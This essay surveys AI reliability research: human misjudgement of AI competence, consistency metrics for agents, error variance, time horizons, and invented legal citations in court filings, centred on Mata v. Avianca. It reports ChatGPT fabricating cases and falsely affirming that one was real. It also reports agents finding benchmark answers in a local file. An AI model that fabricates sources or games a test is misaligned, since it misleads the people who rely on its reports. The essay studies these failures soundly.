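People who saw an AI system answer one question correctly sometimes wrongly became more confident that it would answer another. Meta's Llama 2, for example, answered a question about consumer spending correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players in a soccer match correctly, then failed on an almost identical question.

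Vafa and colleagues show that such generalizations can make a more capable system worse in use. If an AI system can do only arithmetic, a user might give it only arithmetic and get no errors. Another system might also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After seeing it solve a hard calculus problem, the same user might give it all their calculus problems, including the single-variable ones it gets wrong.

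They then compared people's estimated expectations with the performance of eight AI models, all now old. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, but worst when misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much as misplaced doubt.

With a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong, and it doesn't improve when a model gets fewer questions wrong. This result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 would have done the most damage. The eight scores were also very close, from 0.379 to 0.392. On average, people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to get wrong. They had apparently not become better at spotting likely errors as the models improved.

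### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such mistakes because they assume that whatever is difficult for a person is also difficult for AI. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

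Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do better on the easier problems. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly for ChatGPT as for another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, although both failures were equally informative about its ability.

Experience did not reliably correct this. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Each problem was labeled blue or green. The AI solved 66% of the problems of each color, while people solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

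| Final choice | AI with a name and human-like behavior | AI presented as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both colors | 34% | 15% |
| Best policy | 55% | 73% |

Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that made overuse likely, and each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often workers make the same mistake. But participants had a simple label and immediate feedback, which office staff often lack. Making the AI seem less human also helped, and this costs a firm almost nothing.

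People can also reject an AI system for the wrong reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers resembled a sensible reply. A question about which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one. Others misunderstood the question in ways a person would not, and might respond to the same question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but 49% of participants who saw the more sensible errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

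A firm might well prefer the opposite. Staff will notice baby-food advice in a reply about car seats and discard it, but they may send a customer a plausible but wrong answer. A firm that judges AI systems by how strange their errors look could reject a system whose errors are easy to catch and choose one that makes more expensive errors.

The same tendency appears when people predict an AI system's decisions instead of its accuracy. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of an AI's choices were substantially closer to human choices than to the AI's actual choices.

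All this evidence comes from people's encounters with older systems. Users have had more practice since, and Vafa and colleagues suggest repeating their survey over time to see whether expectations change.

### Why a network can fail on a task it has practiced

In Gans's model, the AI makes the best possible use of every answer it has, so it fails only because of gaps in its knowledge. The number-board experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* provides evidence that a neural network can also fail for other reasons.

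Each board has numbers in five slots. The total in one slot makes the board low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being each of the other kinds. When the switch is on, high boards have the 50% chance instead. To predict these odds, the network has to classify the current board and remember the last one that wasn't neutral.

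The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average. But on sequences built to test their memory, the worst predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, the same error that having the switch in the wrong position would produce. In a later version of the experiment, three networks each saw 24,435 boards and together misread 473. On 433 of those, the board's total was close to a cutoff between low, neutral and high, where a tiny difference changes the correct classification.

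Some networks also learned to calculate the totals as a separate output, but the part that made the predictions did not receive it. The three networks with this arrangement misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When the output was connected to the predictions, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39. The training data were the same in both cases, so gaps in the data can't explain the difference. The disconnected networks had largely learned to calculate the totals but made poor use of this ability in their predictions.

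Further training could also destroy an ability. Three networks initially calculated the correct total for all 1,555 possible sequences of numbers in a slot. After one training step aimed only at improving predictions, they got 393, 5 and 518 right. When prediction training was prevented from changing the part that calculated totals, all three kept their perfect scores. If large AI models behave similarly, a developer could make a model worse at one task while improving it at another, which Gans's model rules out.

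We don't know whether they do. These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The experiment used one family of tasks and three networks for each condition. The constructed sequences prove that certain failures exist, but they don't show how often those failures would occur in ordinary use. Some networks failed even when they received the exact totals, for reasons the experiment did not identify. Shu and Wei, cited in the preprint, propose another possible explanation, in which training improves some abilities more than others and changes to one ability affect the rest. The loss of the totals fits this conjecture, but the experiment did not test it.

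## Success and failure on repeated runs of the same task

An AI system can also succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. An accuracy score does not show how often this happens.

Suppose two AI agents each get 90% of a firm's tasks right. The steady agent always fails the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds at the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the task. If each agent runs a randomly chosen task five times, the steady agent has a 90% chance of succeeding all five times, because it always succeeds at 90% of the tasks. The erratic agent's chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

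Outcome consistency puts this difference into a number. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

They then average this over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task, and the erratic agent scores 0.64. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

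An agent that always fails the same tasks is usually easier to manage than an erratic one, because the firm can send those tasks elsewhere. If an agent fails one run in ten at random, a task it has completed five times still has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong on the sixth. Rabanser and colleagues add that a firm may be legally liable if it grants one customer's request and refuses another's in the same circumstances.

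There are two exceptions. The steady agent loses much of its advantage if staff can't recognize the tasks it fails, and these are hard to recognize when they look like the tasks it does well. And repetition can improve the erratic agent. If its failures are independent and each task has one right answer, running it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 90% to at least 97%. The steady agent gains nothing from this. Repetition only helps if the firm can compare the answers before acting on them, as it can with a calculation but not with a refund the agent has already paid.

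### Testing 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

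Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Results still varied, because small rounding differences and changes in server load can alter the output.

The team also reworded each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of dates and data fields, and simulated faults in the agent's tools. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules. Together these tests produced twelve metrics.

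| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, cost and time | Low for success or failure; similar actions in a varying order |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded requests | High for faults and formats; varies widely for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, telling successes from failures, a score combining both | Better calibration; uneven progress in telling successes from failures |
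| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Fewer breaches in recent models; severe ones rare |

Overall reliability, which averages every dimension except safety, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

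How small the improvement in reliability looks depends partly on the scale, though. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded at only 16.7% of tasks, yet its overall reliability score was 0.69, and the highest score was 0.87. Because an agent can score high on reliability while failing most tasks, reliability scores have less room to improve than accuracy does.

### How consistent the agents were

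An earlier preprint of the study understated outcome consistency. Its formula gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so four successes and one failure scored the same as three successes and two failures. In the corrected version, a task with four successes and one failure scores 0.36.

With this correction, the agents' average scores across the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent, so consistency and capability are related to some extent. The fifth most consistent agent has an accuracy of 16.7%, presumably because it failed most tasks on every run.

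These scores are slightly too high, because five runs can all agree by luck. An agent with the same chance p of succeeding at every task would score, on average, (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5. For the erratic agent, this is 0.71 instead of 0.64. We can use the same formula to calculate what a real agent would score if it were equally likely to fail at every task, and compare this with its actual score.

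Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the figures for two generations of OpenAI's models. The GAIA accuracy comes from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and the tracker's average for both benchmarks implies the GAIA consistency.

| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
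| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | about 0.59 |
| Expected score if all tasks were equally risky | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's consistency across repeated runs of the same task is about two-thirds of the way from completely erratic (0.48) to completely steady (1). On GAIA, it is a little less than halfway. A firm could therefore avoid many of GPT-5.5's failures on airline requests by finding the tasks it tends to fail, but this would work less well for open-ended research.

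GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher consistency score on τ-bench than GPT-5.2, but it is also much more accurate, which alone would raise the score. The higher score is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.5 is steadier. GPT-5.2 was already nearly three-quarters of the way to completely steady, and 26 tasks are too few to show that GPT-5.5 is more erratic.

### Confidence, rewording and broken rules

A firm could tolerate inconsistency if staff could tell from the agent's stated confidence which runs had gone wrong. Good calibration isn't enough for this. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which work to check.

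Rabanser and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80% accuracy, scored 0.54, and none of the 15 scored above 0.75. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.57. It has not noticeably improved on GAIA, where some of the newest models score lower than older ones.

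Agents coped well with simulated tool faults, but the test was mild. The test injected a fault into 20% of calls, and the software then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail about a tenth of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so under the published procedure only about 2% of calls still failed after the retries.

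Rewording the requests caused more problems, mainly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that in customer service a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few valid actions, while in web research it can lead the agent to take entirely different steps. Staff and customers reword requests all the time, so a firm will see more variation than it would in runs with identical wording.

The most common rule breach on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about 6% of tasks there, and the average severity of these breaches was 0.6, on a scale where low is 0.25, medium is 0.5 and high is 1. At least a fifth of them must therefore have been high-severity. A fifth of the breaches is little more than 1% of tasks and only a handful of incidents, too few to show much about how bad such an agent's worst errors would be.

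### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

One objection to these measurements is that a capable enough agent would be reliable automatically, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can report complete confidence and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as the steady and erratic agents do.

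The objection has some force even for agents well short of perfect. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its true outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², so an agent that is right 99% of the time must score at least 0.96. But a firm that gives it 100,000 tasks a year would still have 1,000 failures, and would want to know whether they come from one kind of task, which it could give to somebody else, or are spread across many kinds. The consistency score would barely distinguish the two cases. The firm would learn more from the share of failures that happen on tasks the agent usually gets right.

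The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relies on an AI judge to find broken rules. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a local file or on websites, and they blocked the routes they had found before producing the final results.

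### Bias and variance in AI errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of an AI system's error comes from inconsistency. They gave models the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. For squared errors,

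average error = bias² + variance

On a task that an agent passes with probability p, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average error is then the failure rate, and it splits as follows:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For the steady agent this share is 0, because it fails the same tasks on every run. For the erratic agent it is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. The researchers used this kind of calculation for coding, where programs pass or fail a series of tests, and a related one based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

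An agent can improve even as variance accounts for a larger share of its errors and its remaining failures become harder to predict. If an erratic agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on every task, variance's share of its errors also rises from 50% to 90%, although the variance itself falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions. Their clearest result was that variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that took longer reasoning (the text a model generates while working toward an answer). Variance's share was also larger on coding tasks that took more actions.

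Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had a higher variance share than shorter runs, but about the same accuracy. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A firm therefore shouldn't necessarily make its models think less. I suspect that an unusually long run often means the model has gone wrong. If so, a firm could check those runs first.

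Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As model size increased, variance's share of the remaining errors shrank on easy questions but tended to grow on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also showed it, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on one of the two sets of questions.

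A more controlled experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to move step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means that greater size improved the networks' average accuracy more than their consistency.

Averaging E of o4-mini's answers to each science question cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as expected in theory. Majority voting helps the erratic agent in the same way. Both methods are limited because an agent usually can't undo its actions in the world and try again.

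Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The link between long runs and inconsistency is fairly well supported, since it appeared across several models and kinds of task. The prediction about future systems is much less certain, because the main tests used models from 2025 and the study did not investigate what causes the inconsistency. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so some of what they counted as variance was sensitivity to the prompt.

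They also chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believed the models' training goals matched what people wanted. They accept that bias could cause most of the error where training rewards the wrong thing. For example, a customer-service agent trained to resolve cases quickly might grant improper refunds every time, so averaging its answers would not help.

### Success at 50% and 80%

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true gap between the two horizons could be larger.

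If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, so a big gap between the horizons is not surprising. The 80% estimate for Mythos Preview is shorter than 5 hours, perhaps because some fairly short tasks are hard for it.

These horizons average over many tasks, so they can't show whether an agent always fails the same fifth of three-hour tasks or fails each of them one time in five. A firm would have to run each task several times to find out.

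## Invented citations in court filings

Running a task several times shows how often an AI system fails at it, but not the consequences of a failure. Courts are unusual in keeping a public record of those consequences. When a brief relies on a court decision that an AI system made up, the judge often explains in writing who made the mistake, how it was discovered and what the penalty is.

### Mata v. Avianca

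Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for filing claims. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused that limit.

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how the lawyers did their research. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, had practiced for about 30 years, all in state courts. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took to be a powerful search engine. He first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing, and it produced a general argument without any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases,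 and ChatGPT supplied them. The resulting brief relied on six decisions that did not exist.

The invented decisions contained many real details. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named three real federal judges, although one of them sits on a different court. Its docket number and place in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints such decisions, belong to other cases. The longer text was much less convincing. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the claim changes partway through from a man's death to a passenger's missed flight. But a brief usually gives only a decision's name, citation and a sentence or two of its reasoning, and those looked normal.

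The lawyers had several chances to notice that the cases were invented. Schwartz could not find *Varghese* when he searched for it, but assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court, checked its style and grammar but read none of the cases. Two weeks after the brief was filed, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. The lawyers did not admit what had happened until May 25, twelve weeks after filing the brief.

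Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) reported that the court dismissed Mata's claim.

ChatGPT made up the cases, but Castel penalized the lawyers for their own conduct. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had made false statements to the court. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

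### Why a model completes a citation it does not know

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of existing text. It can learn spelling, grammar and the layout of a citation because they follow regular patterns. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model can reliably give it only if the training text includes it. The volume and page number of a court decision are arbitrary in much the same way.

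For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining almost certainly satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. With a huge training set, many possible wrong answers and good calibration, the last three terms are small, so the error rate is at least about s. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

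The proof builds on an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the records. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is then about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how much the text leaves out. Many court decisions probably appear in it rarely or never, since lawyers cite landmark cases constantly and most others rarely.

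A model could still answer "I don't know". But legal writing hardly ever contains those words where a citation belongs, so a model that imitates it will put a citation there.

The second stage, post-training, could correct this habit. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

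p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A guess gains points on average only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 6 points on average. A lawyer's incentives are closer to those of this stricter test, because leaving out a citation weakens an argument a little, while an invented one can discredit the whole brief.

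Kalai and colleagues give a proof for their account of pretraining but only an argument about incentives for post-training. They do not show how much less often models would invent facts if the benchmarks changed. They also do not think invented facts are inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything, though it would be of little use for drafting a brief.

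Readers can't tell from the form of a citation whether it is invented. Someone unsure of a date can show doubt by saying "sometime in autumn", but a citation has to name a volume, page, court and year, so an invented one looks as precise as a real one. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, said in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that AI can easily produce fake citations because they always follow the same template, and that the only way to know whether a case exists is to look it up.

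Repeating a question can reveal some invented answers. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Schwartz's question about whether *Varghese* was real was a much weaker check, because it supplied the invented name and invited a yes.

### Measured rates

In an early study, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots about American federal court cases. Error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The errors include false descriptions of real cases as well as invented cases, because some questions named a real case and asked for its main holding.

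Legal publishers sell tools that search a database and write an answer from the results. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools in a 2025 article. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured invented citations more directly. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the default for free users in its time, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case from its volume and page number. They did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the rates are lower bounds.

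*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked whether each statute section they cited existed. The models answered from memory in one version of the test and could use a search tool in another.

| Test | Systems | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | General chatbots | Answers about federal cases | 58% to 88% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research tools | Queries | 17% to 33% |
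| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Citations | about 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, mid-2024 | Citations | 1.23% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Citations | 6.57% |
| *NitiBench+* | 13 proprietary models with search | Cited sections of statutes | at or near zero |
| *NitiBench+* | Small models that rarely used the search tool | Cited sections of statutes | 2% to 24% |

The drop from 58% to 6.57% does not measure progress, because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of citations. Even a low rate per citation can leave many documents with at least one invented citation. The documents in the ChatGPT test contained about 11 citations on average. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, about half of such documents would contain at least one invention. At 1.23%, about 13% would. Inventions probably cluster in the same documents, which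 would make these shares smaller.

GPT-5.1 had a significantly higher error rate than the best GPT-4o model, so newer models had not steadily improved. The theory of rare facts explains part of the pattern, because less famous cases are harder to get right. They are also harder for a reader to verify. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations in other decisions, while the median for GPT-4o's cases was as low as 105. But GPT-4o had the lowest error rate even though it cited the least famous cases, so obscurity does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

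The Thai results are more encouraging. Even from memory, the best models almost never invented a section. When models had the search tool, how often they invented sections depended almost entirely on whether they used it. However, a country's statute book is much smaller than American case law. CourtListener, a free database of American court records, can match more than 18 million citations. Models that search well might do nearly as well with American cases, but the Thai test cannot show that.

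These rates can also be wrong if the reference list is incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of a national registry of court decisions. The measured rate fell from 15–21% with the first version to 0.1–1.1% with the second, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Westlaw as well as CourtListener.

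A cited case can be real and still not help the client. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Looking up a citation will expose an invented case in seconds, but only a lawyer who knows the client's position is likely to notice an unnecessary concession.

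AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent running GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about three in five of its warnings were false. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found 63%, and only about a quarter of its warnings were false. Wrong page references were especially hard to detect, partly because the page numbers of many decisions are available only in paid databases.

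### The cases courts have recorded

Charlotin has kept a list of court decisions involving such errors since 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI system had made up, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The list contained 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 a year later. By October 10, 2026, it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to a count by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Simon Willison, a software developer, had expected the publicity around *Mata* to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, had expected the technology to improve enough to solve the problem, but he admits in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) that he was wrong.

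The number of new cases kept growing at least until the middle of 2026. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of the year, compared with 526 in all of 2025. The monthly number may have leveled off since then. *Commit or Abstain?* reports 1,264 cases worldwide in 2026 up to some point in October. If about two-thirds of the cases in the first half were American, as in the list overall, there were about 140 a month worldwide before July and perhaps 120 to 130 a month afterward. But recent decisions take time to reach the list, and that delay alone could explain the small drop.

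People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American cases, or 59%. Another 587 involve lawyers, rising from 4 cases in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. In Lee's British collection, 64% of entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

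Firms with money and experience also have this problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that hallucinations appeared in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. Vaquill found that the list names a tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer cases. About 57 of these involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned ChatGPT but didn't check the output of other tools would still risk filing invented citations.

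Legal Reader also describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53% the case did not exist, in 26% the filing misrepresented a real case, and in 20% it contained a false quotation. The true share of misrepresentation is probably higher, because proving that a case does not exist takes a judge much less time than proving that someone has misread a real one.

### What the errors cost

Most American lawyers on the list received no recorded penalty. Vaquill counted 158 lawyer cases with a dollar figure above $1 and 116 with a professional sanction. Even if no case had both, at least 313 of the 587 cases, or 53%, had neither. Many decisions ended in a warning or required the lawyer to explain the error. The records are incomplete, so some penalties may be missing.

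Among the cases with a dollar figure, the median penalty was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. A $3,000 penalty is unlikely to put a law firm out of business, but some courts have also suspended lawyers. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. A Colorado lawyer was suspended in 2023 for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days, after he failed to report invented cases and falsely blamed an intern.

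How lawyers behaved after invented citations were discovered often mattered more than the citations themselves. In the $110,204 case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, which the court called a coverup. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A firm can therefore limit its loss even after a severe error reaches the judge, if somebody checks the complaint and reports the truth at once.

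Some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told The Straits Times. The newspaper describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

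Much of the harm from invented citations falls on people other than the lawyer who filed them. The opposing side pays its lawyers to search for cases that do not exist, and judges and clerks lose time they need for other work. The median penalty does not include these losses unless the court orders the lawyer to pay for them.

### What the count cannot show

The number of recorded cases is roughly the product of four quantities:

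AI-assisted filings × share with an invention × share filed without an adequate check × share that a court discovers and writes about

Nobody has measured how many AI-assisted filings there are across the courts, so Charlotin's list cannot give an error rate. If AI-assisted filings rose tenfold while the share with an invention halved, the number of cases would still rise fivefold. The list could therefore grow rapidly even as models improved. It could also grow because lawyers became more careless while models stayed the same. Charlotin suggested in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* that the problem persists because AI is "just too good — but not perfect", which would make lawyers less inclined to check it.

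Detection has also changed. Since 2024, the nonprofit behind CourtListener has offered software that can check every citation in a brief at once, and judges now know what to look for. As people check more citations, they find more errors, including human ones. When Liu and colleagues ran their checking agent on briefs from before 2022, it found more than ten citation mistakes that the human authors had missed. Charlotin also relies partly on readers to send him cases, and he probably receives more now that courts and newspapers cite his list.

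Other errors never reach the list. A lawyer who discovers an invented case before filing deletes it, and the parties may settle before anyone checks the brief. Courts usually rely on the opposing side to check a brief, but this can fail if both sides make the same mistake. The Straits Times reports a Mississippi case in which a judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases. She fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from her district for two years.

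Judges can also issue orders with invented citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by another federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeals decision and misquoted the law being challenged. A law clerk had used an AI tool to write the order. The judge called the mistakes clerical, but in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit canceled a later injunction in the case and sent it to a different judge.

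## How the severity of AI errors is distributed

Court records cover only the errors that reached a judge. Measuring how often an AI system makes mild and severe errors requires grading all its answers, including the harmless ones. Researchers have done this for factual questions, office work and medical advice, and found severe errors in all three. But the evidence that AI errors have a heavy tail is much weaker than the title of the most detailed study suggests.

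### Grading 10,000 answers

In ERRORQUAKE, Wang, an independent researcher, asked each of 21 AI models 10,000 factual questions. The questions cover eight fields, including law, finance and biology, and the hardest include traps meant to make the models invent answers. All the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

Each answer received a score from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong minor detail scores 1, and the wrong year for a major event scores 2. An answer whose central claim is wrong scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4.

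Wang summarizes each model's errors with a slope, b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

log₁₀ N(m) = constant − b × m

Each extra point of severity makes errors 10^b times rarer, so a smaller b means that a larger share of a model's errors are severe. In 85 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models, the two error rates were within five percentage points of each other, but the 95% confidence intervals for b did not overlap.

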